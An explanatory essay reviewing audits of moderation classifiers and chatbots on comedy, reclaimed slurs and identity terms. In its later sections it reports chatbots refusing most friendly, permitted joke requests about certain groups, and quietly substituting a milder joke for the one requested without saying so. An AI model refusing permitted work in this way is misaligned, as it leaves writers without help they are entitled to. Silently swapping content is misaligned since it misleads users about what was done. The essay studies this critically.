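Hartmann and colleagues ran the larger audit, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts, and compared eight minority or marginalised groups. Their main measure for groups is the AUC. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin. For each group, they mixed texts about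 the group with an equal number from the whole dataset. These are the results for Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that average about 48 words:

| Texts about | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 92% | 72% | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Black people | 86% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 87% |
| Disabled people | 96% | 45% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Women | 95% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 94% |
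| Jewish people | 91% | 58% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Latino people | 95% | 73% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 85% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| Muslims | 89% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% |

Four of the five services did worst on text about black and LGBTQIA+ people. Google did worst on text about disabled people, where it performed worse than random guessing. Perspective scored highly partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published this dataset. The ranking of groups also changes with the dataset. On HateXplain, OpenAI's best result was for text about LGBTQIA+ people, at 95 per cent.

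The AUC doesn't show which way a classifier errs. Google's results on ToxiGen show this most plainly. ToxiGen is a dataset of mostly machine-written sentences, many of them insulting without using insulting words. It contained 200 hateful and 200 acceptable sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 toxic, so a filter set up this way would block nearly all of them, hateful or not. In the worst cases, the false positive rate reached 99 per cent.

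Across all groups, error rates varied widely with the type of text. On HateXplain, whose posts are short and often crude, the services wrongly flagged between 41 per cent (OpenAI) and 77 per cent (Google) of the acceptable texts, but missed at most 21 per cent of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the acceptable texts but missed 75 per cent of the hateful ones. Some of the apparent false positives may have been correct. Two of the researchers reread a sample and judged that 10 per cent of OpenAI's were hateful. They were unsure about, or could not explain, another 13 per cent.

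To find out which words caused the errors, the researchers hid parts of the misclassified sentences and recorded how the scores changed. "Gay", "Muslim", "Chinese", "Christians" and "kill" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. "Lucky" and "health" were among those that helped hateful sentences to pass. Counter-speech, in which someone quotes or describes bigotry to condemn it, made up only 6 to 9 per cent of the sampled false positives for each service. Comedians who ridicule bigots by imitating them should expect to be misclassified at least as often, because they leave out the condemnation.

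### Abuse that avoids the obvious words

A classifier that relies on identity words and slurs will also under-block, because people can express hate without using either. The live-streaming site Twitch offers broadcasters a tool called AutoMod that screens viewers' chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through private channels. With its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful messages overall and let through 94 per cent of those in one dataset of veiled hate.

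The researchers then took 110 offensive messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had allowed, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group. AutoMod removed all 110. The opinions in the messages had not changed, so the slurs must have triggered the removals.

AutoMod passed 84 per cent of the harmless messages in the four datasets, but it did much worse on harmless sentences containing sensitive phrases. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 such phrases, none of them slurs, and had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest, although Twitch's own guidelines allow people to use such terms in an empowering way when the intent is clear. Because the 20 phrases were picked for their sensitivity, the test doesn't show how often this happens in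 ordinary chat, but a comedian writing about her own identity is likely to need phrases of this kind.

Earlier messages didn't affect what AutoMod blocked. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. A tool that evaluates one message at a time can't connect a punchline to a set-up in an earlier message. AutoMod screens what viewers type, so its error rates don't carry over to AI writing tools.

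### The few tests that include comedy

Most of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to comedy. HateXplain and Civil Comments consist of posts and comments, and ToxiGen consists of statements about groups. The film summaries used by Proebsting and colleagues must cover some comedies, but a summary leaves out the jokes.

The Social Bias Inference Corpus differs in that many of its posts come from Reddit forums for offensive jokes. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services on it. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the acceptable posts and missed 53 per cent of the hateful ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged 22 per cent and missed 55 per cent. Only Google's service wrongly flagged a larger share of acceptable posts than it missed of hateful ones. The Twitch researchers, who used the same corpus, found that AutoMod passed 91 per cent of the acceptable posts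 but caught only 19 per cent of those that every rater had found offensive.

On the material closest to comedy, then, classifiers mostly let too much through. This counts against the view that they suppress offensive humour across the board, but it counts less against the concerns of the comedians in the 2023 workshops. Neither audit reports the jokes separately from the other posts, and neither tested material that comedians had written about their own groups. An Asian woman's monologue about herself has little in common with an anonymous joke about Asian women on a forum for cruel jokes.

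An earlier study, *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), did test professional comedy scripts, though the system it examined is no longer in use. In late 2023, the researchers collected summaries of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular American television shows. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to write scripts from the summaries, and ran the results through OpenAI's classifier. It flagged 18.6 per cent of the GPT-3.5 scripts and 17.2 per cent of the GPT-4 scripts. It also flagged 69 per cent of the 81 real scripts they submitted, including half of those from shows with a PG rating.

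Script length explains some of the difference between real and generated scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while those generated in the researchers' trials were about 576 words long, so a real script had about twenty times as many chances to contain something violent. Violence was by far the most common problem in both, and scores for hate were very low.

Comedy and romance had the lowest scores of any genre among the generated scripts. Once Mahomed and colleagues controlled for age rating and other genres, being a comedy made no significant difference to the chance of a flag. Animation increased that chance, mainly because of high scores for harassment. But the animated shows on the list included *The Simpsons*, *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, which are all rude comedies, so the result for animation may partly reflect an effect of insult comedy that is hidden in the average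 for all comedies. The researchers also looked for differences between identities but found too few relevant episodes to draw conclusions. OpenAI has since replaced the classifier they tested, so their percentages describe what ChatGPT users faced in 2023, around the time of the workshops.

### Services that disagree

Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on the same 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of them hateful. The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's classifiers, Perspective, and four general language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. OpenAI's classifier gave hateful statements about "woke people" an average score of 0.42, while Mistral's gave the same statements 0.94. For statements about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. The systems agreed most closely about sexual orientation, gender and race, and least about education, class and interest groups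 such as animal rights activists.

Some of this disagreement arises only because the companies' scores are on different scales, so a 0.6 from one needn't mean the same as a 0.6 from another. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of verdicts that OpenAI's classifier flags text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text scoring above about 0.63. The general language models had no single threshold. For example, the score at which Claude called a sentence hate speech varied with the group mentioned in it.

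Other differences between the classifiers are about what counts as hate. Mistral's classifier gave scores above 0.99 to sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. The paper treats Mistral's high scores as false positives because the sentences are friendly, but many people would consider those scores correct. If a satirist played a Klansman, Mistral's classifier would flag his lines and OpenAI's would not. The classifiers' scores differed in a similar way on friendly sentences that contain slurs, which matters for people who use reclaimed slurs.

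### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective, the service with the mildest speech suppression in Proebsting and colleagues' audit, will stop working after 31 December 2026. The company attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it will not help users move to another product.

Comedians may not notice the closure of Perspective, which was never the main filter on chatbots, but many researchers have used its scores as a standard measure of how toxic a text or a language model is. Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements once it has gone. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, draw lessons from the closure for people who build research on such services. The loss is particularly unfortunate for the study of identity words, because Jigsaw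 had worked on the problem for years and published more about its data and methods than its competitors did. Its good results suggest that this work was effective.

Jigsaw mentions various alternatives to Perspective without naming any. Many users will probably turn to general language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a reply on behalf of the forum software company Discourse recommends a feature that uses an AI model to sort posts and can be adapted to "the specificities of each community". A forum for disabled comedians could presumably tell the model in its instructions that members joke about their own conditions. Perspective's users could choose a threshold but could not give it instructions.

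General models still sometimes treat identity words as signs of harm. In one audit, Claude and Llama Guard, which both work from written instructions, were more likely to flag acceptable text about non-Christian religions. However, the audit used generic instructions, and the models are now several generations old. Shukla and colleagues found that language models given Twitch's guidelines judged messages better than AutoMod did. None of these audits gave a model information about who was speaking and to whom.

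## Reclaimed slurs and the missing speaker

Drag queens have a form of comedy called reading, in which performers trade witty, often cutthroat mock insults. The television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race* has a regular reading challenge, which *Haute couture?* (2023) examines as a genre of its own. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) drew on linguistic research that treats this "mock impoliteness" as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. The study used Perspective, the classifier that Jigsaw is about to close, to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

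This is partly because Perspective mainly detects rudeness. A white nationalist can argue for expelling people in polite language, while a drag queen may greet her best friend with an obscenity. When the researchers read the tweets, they also found that Perspective had misclassified words that are usually offensive but have a different meaning among LGBTQ speakers.

### A drag show removed from Instagram

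In May 2024, a drag performer posted a video of their act on Instagram. In the caption, they thanked the people who had helped with the show and called themselves a "faggy martyr". Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the post because "faggy" is a form of a slur on its banned list. Its rules make an exception for slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, but Meta did not apply it.

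The performer appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* reports the performer's explanation that they were queer and trans, that they used the word with pride, and that the post helped them get bookings. Meta restored the post after the Board raised the case, and admitted in a 2025 statement, also titled *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, that the removal was an error. The case should have been easy, since the performer was visibly on stage in drag and used the word about themself.

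The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more posts that Meta wrongly removed. In one, a Greek drag queen uses a slur for gay men to describe her own walk and clothes on a podcast. In another, a man in Ecuador greets a friend with a word that can be a slur for indigenous and mestizo people. The post closest to stand-up is a rap battle. A black rapper had used the n-word repeatedly in an earlier performance, and his white opponent repeated the sequence with "cracker" in its place. The user who posted it called it a friendly, artistic exchange. A filter that blocked either word would have ruined the joke, because the audience needs to remember the original lines to enjoy the reply.

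The Board took these cases after users had appealed, and Meta conceded all of them, so they don't show how often such errors happen. Human moderators make these errors too. In an earlier case about reclaimed Arabic words, three moderators each wrongly found a violation. People can make the same mistakes as classifiers when they have no more information than a classifier has. In a case about an Argentine poem that its author had posted as a series of images, the Board thought it "virtually impossible" for the reviewer to judge the slurs correctly without seeing the whole series.

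Meta now lets users add context when they appeal, partly in response to the Board. This gives the company some information about the speaker, but only after it has removed the post.

### How the same word can mean opposite things

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues explain that a slur both assigns someone to a group and expresses an attitude towards that group. When members of the group use the word among themselves, it still names the group, but the attitude can change from contempt to affection.

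The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two forms of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people present the word as an acceptable name for the group, as many have done with "queer". In insular reclamation, the word remains unacceptable in general but expresses camaraderie within the group. The n-word is the standard example. Insular reclamation is particularly awkward for a filter because the taboo persists, and part of the warmth comes from sharing a word that outsiders may not use.

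Knowing that a speaker belongs to the group a slur targets does not settle every case. Gay men can use a slur as a sincere insult against other gay men, and outsiders can quote one to condemn it or discuss its history.

Dorn and colleagues measured how much the perceived harm of a slur depends on who uses it. They collected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They chose tweets that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, had rated highly toxic but in which a slur might be harmless. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with different LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting sentences, with two annotators for each sentence. They labelled 15.5 per cent of the sentences harmful assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4 per cent assuming the author was an outsider.

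These figures show why a filter that sees only text cannot solve the problem. If a fraction *p* of the people who write a typical sentence of this kind belong to the group, the probability that the sentence is harmful is

P(harmful | text) = 0.155*p* + 0.824(1 − *p*).

If 80 per cent of the writers are insiders, the probability is about 0.29, and a filter designed to minimise errors will let the sentence through. If only 20 per cent are insiders, the probability is about 0.69, and the same filter will block the sentence for everyone. The decision that minimises errors changes when insiders make up about 48 per cent. Improving how the filter analyses the sentence would not help, because the sentence is identical in both cases.

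Some sentences do contain clues about the speaker. One template describes the group with the words "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" suggests an insider making fun of her own community, though an outsider could also use the word to pose as a member.

The annotators' instructions explain some of the gap between 15.5 and 82.4 per cent. They listed eleven kinds of harm, and nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively, counted only if an outsider wrote the post. An insider's post was harmful only if it caused someone reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. This rule is a moral position, though one many people would accept, and it guarantees that the author's identity will make a large difference.

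### Insiders who disagree

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the targeted groups to assess 300 short texts. IYKYK stands for "if you know, you know". The n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and "bitch" each appeared in a hundred of the texts. Nearly half of the texts came from Twitter, and almost all the others came from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to try to fool a hate-speech classifier. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators completed 21 annotation tasks, each covering the texts for one slur. For each text they answered questions such as whether the slur was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the text as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, first supposing that the author was an insider and then an outsider.

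The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is how much the annotators disagreed, and D_e is how much they would have disagreed if their answers had been shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two annotators differ on 40 per cent of posts where shuffled answers would differ on 50 per cent, alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually regard 0.8 as high.

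Across all the questions, alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The annotators agreed most about whether a post was derogatory, but alpha for that question still ranged only from 0.19 to 0.33.

The missing speaker does not fully explain the disagreement among annotators. Even when they were told to suppose that the author was an insider, their agreement on whether to report the post was low, with an alpha between 0.17 and 0.20. They still didn't know the author's tone, the author's relationship with the person addressed, or what had come before. Two annotators labelled a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some posts containing the f-slur were about cigarettes, for which British and Australian speakers use a shortened form of the word.

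Alpha was −0.06 for the question about reporting n-word posts by outsiders, but this may overstate the disagreement. If nearly everyone would report nearly all of those posts, alpha can fall to about zero even though the answers are almost identical, because shuffling them would also produce very little disagreement.

The annotators were also an unusual group. Chance and colleagues recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work on AI, and gave them no training. They do not claim that the group is representative, and argue that no small sample could speak for a whole community. The disagreement among the annotators is still informative, because they had much in common professionally.

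Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why insiders differ. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed by cisgender gay men, a group they did not belong to. Another interviewee distinguished the spelling of the n-word ending in *-a*, which black speakers more often reclaim, from the one ending in *-er*, which more strongly signals malice. A rule that lets "members of the group" use a slur therefore has to define the group, and insiders may not agree on the definition.

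Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's scores. For each post *i*, let *hᵢ* be the proportion of annotators who would report it and *sᵢ* Perspective's score for an attack on someone's identity. The average gap over *n* posts is

(|*h₁* − *s₁*| + |*h₂* − *s₂*| + … + |*hₙ* − *sₙ*|) / *n*.

| Posts containing | Gap if the author is an insider | Gap if the author is an outsider |
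|---|---|---|
| The f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| The b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| The n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what annotators would want if every author were an outsider, and far from what they would want if the author were black. It never scored an n-word post below 0.40. The pattern was reversed for the b-word, perhaps because so many people now use the word casually. Even so, "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!", which could easily open a stand-up routine, scored 0.55 higher than the proportion of annotators who would have reported it if an insider had written it.

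### Newer systems on the same posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective and eight newer models on the 300 posts. Four of the newer models were built for moderation: OpenAI's classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The study asked the general models whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Some of the moderation systems can't answer such a question, so the study counted their flags as "derogatory".

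They compared the results with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model labels half the posts reclaimed and the annotators label 59 per cent reclaimed, roughly the true figure for these posts. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so if they agree on 65 per cent, kappa is (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.30.

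Across all three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so even the best result was modest and some systems did worse than chance. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every kappa was negative and the highest was Llama 3's 0.04. The general models did not consistently beat the specialised ones.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all of the derogatory ones. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. It almost always labelled the flagged posts as hate, although its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which a friendly in-group greeting does not do. OpenAI's classifier erred in both directions, giving high scores to many reclaimed posts and scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the b-word.

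Chance and Chang suggest that these failures affect black users most, though they acknowledge that their results can't establish the cause. The n-word result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the human labels were also least reliable there. When the earlier study combined both forms of reclamation into one label, the annotators' alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. A different handful of annotators might have produced quite different majority votes on the n-word posts, so even an excellent model could have scored badly. WildGuard's result does not have this weakness, because a system that flags everything is ignoring context whichever labels are right.

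WildGuard's poor results are partly excusable, because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and the researchers gave it posts that were neither. All eight models are also old, dating from 2024 or before, and several are small enough to run on a good home computer. Companies still use some of them for moderation, but the results are weak evidence of how today's leading models would handle the same posts.

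Short posts are also a poor substitute for stage comedy. A comedian's script is much longer, and by the time she reaches the slur she may have mentioned her girlfriend and her first Pride march. That gives a model more evidence about the speaker than any of these posts. But she may also say the same slur as a bigot she is impersonating in one line and as her best friend in the next.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

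An obvious remedy is to explain reclamation to the model, which Chance and Chang tested by adding definitions to the prompt. Their revised prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as an expression of a low opinion of someone. It also told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group, an assumption the annotators had also made. The original prompt did not include this assumption, so the test can't separate its effect from that of the definitions.

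The longer prompt brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Chance and Chang also report an improvement for OpenAI's classifier, which is surprising because it normally returns only scores and doesn't take instructions. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 have fixed policies, so the researchers could not test the longer prompt on them.

The models' explanations changed more uniformly. Without the definitions, the models had cited features of the post, such as laughing emojis or affectionate language. When given the definitions, they repeated the prompt's wording whichever answer they gave. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why uses of the n-word were *derogatory*. The explanations became less useful to anyone who wanted to check the models, though this doesn't prove that the models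 had stopped examining the posts.

ShieldGemma had the most impressive improvement on paper. It reads a written policy and estimates the probability that a text violates it. The researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In this test, precision is the share of posts labelled as reclaimed that were reclaimed, and recall is the share of reclaimed posts that the system labelled as reclaimed. For ShieldGemma, any post it did not flag counts as labelled reclaimed.

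The amendment lowered the estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two reductions were almost the same, 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the reduction was larger for derogatory posts. ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient. That was enough to raise its score, because most of the posts were reclaimed and it had been flagging too many of them. A filter that ignored the posts and let some through at random would show the same effect:

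| Posts let through at random | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The last row describes a switched-off filter, which performs better than the amended ShieldGemma. A comedian might be happy with no filter, but people abused with the slur would lose protection.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions cannot replace judgement in these cases, and suggest sending them to human reviewers. That could work for posts on a social network, if the reviewers see more than Meta's did. It is less practical for a chatbot, whose users expect an answer in seconds and may not want a stranger to read their drafts.

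### Telling the model who is speaking

Dorn and colleagues had already tested a simpler addition. They gave GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral the definition of harm their annotators had used and asked the models to score the sentences. In a second version of the prompt, they also stated whether the author belonged to the group the slur targets.

The F1 scores measure how well the models found *harmful* sentences. For insiders' sentences, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 0.30 to 0.39 when the prompt stated the author's identity, while LLaMA 2's and Mistral's hardly changed. When the prompt also included four worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 0.47 and LLaMA 2 reached 0.53, but Mistral fell to 0.30. Even in LLaMA 2's best result, about six in ten of the insiders' sentences it flagged were harmless.

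The same models scored much higher on outsiders' sentences, with GPT-3.5 reaching 0.81 when the prompt stated the author's identity. This does not show that they understood outsiders better. Annotators labelled about 82 per cent of those sentences harmful, so a filter that flagged all of them would have an F1 of about 0.90. Flagging all the insiders' sentences would give an F1 of about 0.27, only slightly below GPT-3.5's original 0.30.

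The models did no better when the sentence itself made clear that an insider had written it. No F1 score on those 464 sentences exceeded 0.24. That figure overstates the failure. The reported results imply that only about 15 of the sentences were harmful, so a few dozen false alarms are enough to make the score very low. But GPT-3.5, without the added statement, wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless sentences.

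The models seem to have reacted largely to the slur itself. Without information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19 per cent of the variation in their scores, compared with at most 5 per cent for the human annotators. The slur's influence shrank as the researchers added context. That gives some reason to expect better results from newer models, which generally follow instructions more reliably, but Dorn and colleagues' experiment can't confirm it.

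A platform that doesn't know who wrote a post could try to guess. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that does this for Italian and Spanish tweets. A language model first estimated how likely each tweet's author was to be LGBTQ+, based on the tweet and the author's profile. The team then trained a second model to make the same prediction and combined what it had learned with a hate-speech model. The combined model was statistically no better than an ordinary model that used only the text.

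Better guesses about authors' identities might improve the results, but a system that can reliably work out who is gay would also be useful to people who want to harm them. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for this reason, saying it supports surveillance. A chatbot has less need to guess than a social network does, because it can ask the writer who she is and who will be in the audience.

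## Which jokes chatbots refuse: who speaks and who is the target

When a comedian tells a chatbot that she belongs to the group in her joke, the chatbot has information that a classifier reading only the joke lacks. Whether it then writes the joke depends on what it learned to react to when its developers trained it to refuse.

### How a group's name can trigger a refusal

Suppose most requests for jokes about a certain group in a chatbot's training examples are hostile, so raters mostly prefer answers that decline. The chatbot could learn to refuse hostile requests, or to refuse any request for a joke that names the group, which is a simpler rule and earns nearly the same ratings.

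An invented scoring scheme shows when the simpler rule pays. Writing a friendly joke earns 1 point, writing a hostile one costs 5, and refusing scores 0. If a share *f* of the requests about a group are friendly and the chatbot can't tell which, writing every joke scores on average

*f* − 5(1 − *f*) = 6*f* − 5.

Writing the jokes beats refusing only when *f* is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If 90 per cent of the requests about lawyers are friendly, the chatbot does best to write all the jokes. If 70 per cent of the requests about deaf people are friendly, it does best to refuse them all, including the friendly ones.

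Modern chatbots can usually recognise hostility, and one that can would score higher by refusing only the hostile requests. But training will teach it to do this only if the examples include enough friendly requests for jokes about the group and the raters reward the resulting jokes. If raters are uncomfortable with any joke about deaf people, even a very capable chatbot will learn to refuse joke requests that mention them.

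There is some evidence that belittling jokes in public collections are mostly about minorities. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, searched 10,000 jokes for ones that disparage a single group. They kept 119 about black people, 22 about Asian people and none about white people. They wanted to include jokes about white and rich people for balance but found too few. Companies publish little about the examples they use to train chatbots to refuse requests, so outsiders cannot check whether those examples have the same imbalance.

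If raters prefer a pleasant joke to a lecture, training can also teach the chatbot to substitute a milder joke without saying so. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks for a man's joke about women being bad at driving and gets one about a man too stubborn to ask for directions. After an open refusal, the user would at least have known to rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

### Swapping the speaker and the target

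For their main experiment on refusals, Kim and colleagues wrote 80 joke requests, each with one blank for the speaker and one for the joke's target. Half were openly friendly, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about the target's hairstyle. The other half were openly hostile, such as a request for a joke that attacks the target for being stupid. The settings included group chats, speeches, workshops and short videos.

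The researchers filled the blanks from a list of 33 identities in ten categories, including race, religion, disability, wealth and profession. Speaker and target always came from the same category, which gave 121 combinations, including 33 in which both had the same identity. They also sent a version of each request that named no speaker. The five models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4, and each received 12,320 requests.

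GPT-4o then judged whether each answer contained the joke the user had asked for, ignoring any warnings or disclaimers. A milder joke, or one that left out the target, counted as a refusal. A second model, Llama 3, judged all the answers again and found a difference in the same direction for 42 of the 44 pairs of identities. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 97 per cent of a sample of 1,540, so the automated judging is probably not a serious weakness.

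The first measure is the asymmetric refusal rate. If RR(A→B) is the percentage of requests refused when A jokes about B, then

ARR = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|.

On average, Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini refused 71 per cent of requests for an American's joke about Chinese people and 41 per cent of requests for a Chinese person's joke about Americans. The difference, called the asymmetric refusal rate, is 30 percentage points. The requests differed only in which nationality was the speaker and which was the target, so that swap must account for the difference, apart from some random variation in the answers.

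Kim and colleagues report the pair with the largest gaps in each category. These are four of the ten, in percentage points:

| Pair | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |

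In every row, the models refused more often when the second group joked about the first. They more readily wrote jokes that punch up than jokes that punch down, even in less obvious cases such as software engineers and janitors.

According to the paper's summary, models refused jokes by privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often". That figure is a difference in percentage points and comes from a single comparison, between wealthy and poor people on Claude. On Grok, the gap for the same pair was 3.8 points.

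A model that refuses almost nothing or almost everything must have small gaps between groups. Refusing almost nothing may fully explain Grok's small gaps outside race. Claude refused almost everything, so its 16.3-point gap between black and white people doesn't show that it was permissive about jokes on race. Grok's 25-point gap for the same pair is harder to dismiss, because its developer, xAI, trained it with fewer restrictions than its competitors use.

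### How many friendly jokes the models refused

Kim and colleagues argue that a fair model would refuse malicious jokes in both directions. By that standard, a model is right to refuse to write a white person's attack on black people, but wrong to write a black person's attack on white people. Half of the requests were malicious, so high refusal rates alone don't prove over-blocking. The paper doesn't report refusal rates for friendly and malicious requests separately, but some of the overall rates are too high for the malicious requests alone to explain.

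GPT-4o's refusals of jokes about black and white people are the clearest example. When a white speaker joked about black people, 62.7 per cent of its refusals were direct, with no alternative offered, compared with 25 per cent when a black speaker joked about white people. In the latter case, it wrote a substitute joke in 47.5 per cent of refusals. There were 80 requests in each direction, and the refusal rates differed by 43.8 points. The only totals that fit these percentages are 75 refusals for the white speaker and 40 for the black speaker.

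Only 40 of the requests were hostile, so GPT-4o must have refused at least 35 of the 40 friendly requests for a white person's joke about black people. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since a "lighthearted" joke about a group's spending habits can easily turn into an insult, and some of the answers counted as refusals may have been harmless jokes that left out the target. Even so, a filter that stops nearly every friendly request is hard to defend.

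The same calculation applies to the American and Chinese example. Even if the four models refused every hostile request for an American's joke about Chinese people, they must also have refused at least 42 per cent of the friendly ones, which is over-blocking. They fulfilled 59 per cent of all requests for a Chinese person's joke about Americans, so on average they wrote at least 7 of the 40 hostile jokes, which is under-blocking.

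The chatbots also refused in different ways. Nearly 87 per cent of Claude's refusals were direct, while DeepSeek, when it refused, usually suggested a different kind of joke without writing one. GPT-4o's refusals were split mainly between direct refusals and substitute jokes. The researchers classified substitutes that the chatbot announced separately from those it did not, but the paper gives no overall rate for the unannounced ones.

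### The target matters more than an outsider's identity

The second measure, the speaker effect, compares requests that name a speaker with the same requests without one:

SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B).

RR(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B when the request doesn't say who is joking. A positive effect means naming the speaker made the model refuse more often. For jokes about bisexual people, naming a straight speaker raised Claude's refusal rate by 20 points. For jokes about able-bodied people, naming a blind speaker lowered DeepSeek's refusal rate by 30 points.

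Those are extreme cases. Excluding people who joke about their own group, there are 88 ordered pairs of identities and five models, which makes 440 speaker effects. Only 36 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 22. Some of the significant effects also contradict the idea of punching up. Claude was 15 points more likely to refuse a joke about Christians when the speaker was identified as Muslim or Hindu.

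So I doubt that the models were mainly weighing the speaker's power against the target's, as talk of punching up and down suggests. A model that protected some groups from jokes, whoever told them, would show nearly the same asymmetry. It would refuse an able-bodied person's joke about disabled people and allow the reverse, because it protects disabled people but not able-bodied people. This fits the account of refusal by name. Kim and colleagues reach the related conclusion that models treat demographic cues as a proxy for harm.

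### People who joke about their own group

The comedians' complaint was about their own identities, and Kim and colleagues did test this case, though they report it only in an appendix. In Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini, refusals fell for all 33 identities when the speaker belonged to the group in the joke. These are the changes, in percentage points, compared with requests that named no speaker:

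| Joking about their own group | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | −27.5 | −35.0 | −31.3 | −21.3 | −18.8 |
| Asian people | −25.0 | −30.0 | −36.3 | −22.5 | −5.0 |
| Gay people | −31.3 | −26.3 | −31.3 | −23.8 | −1.3 |
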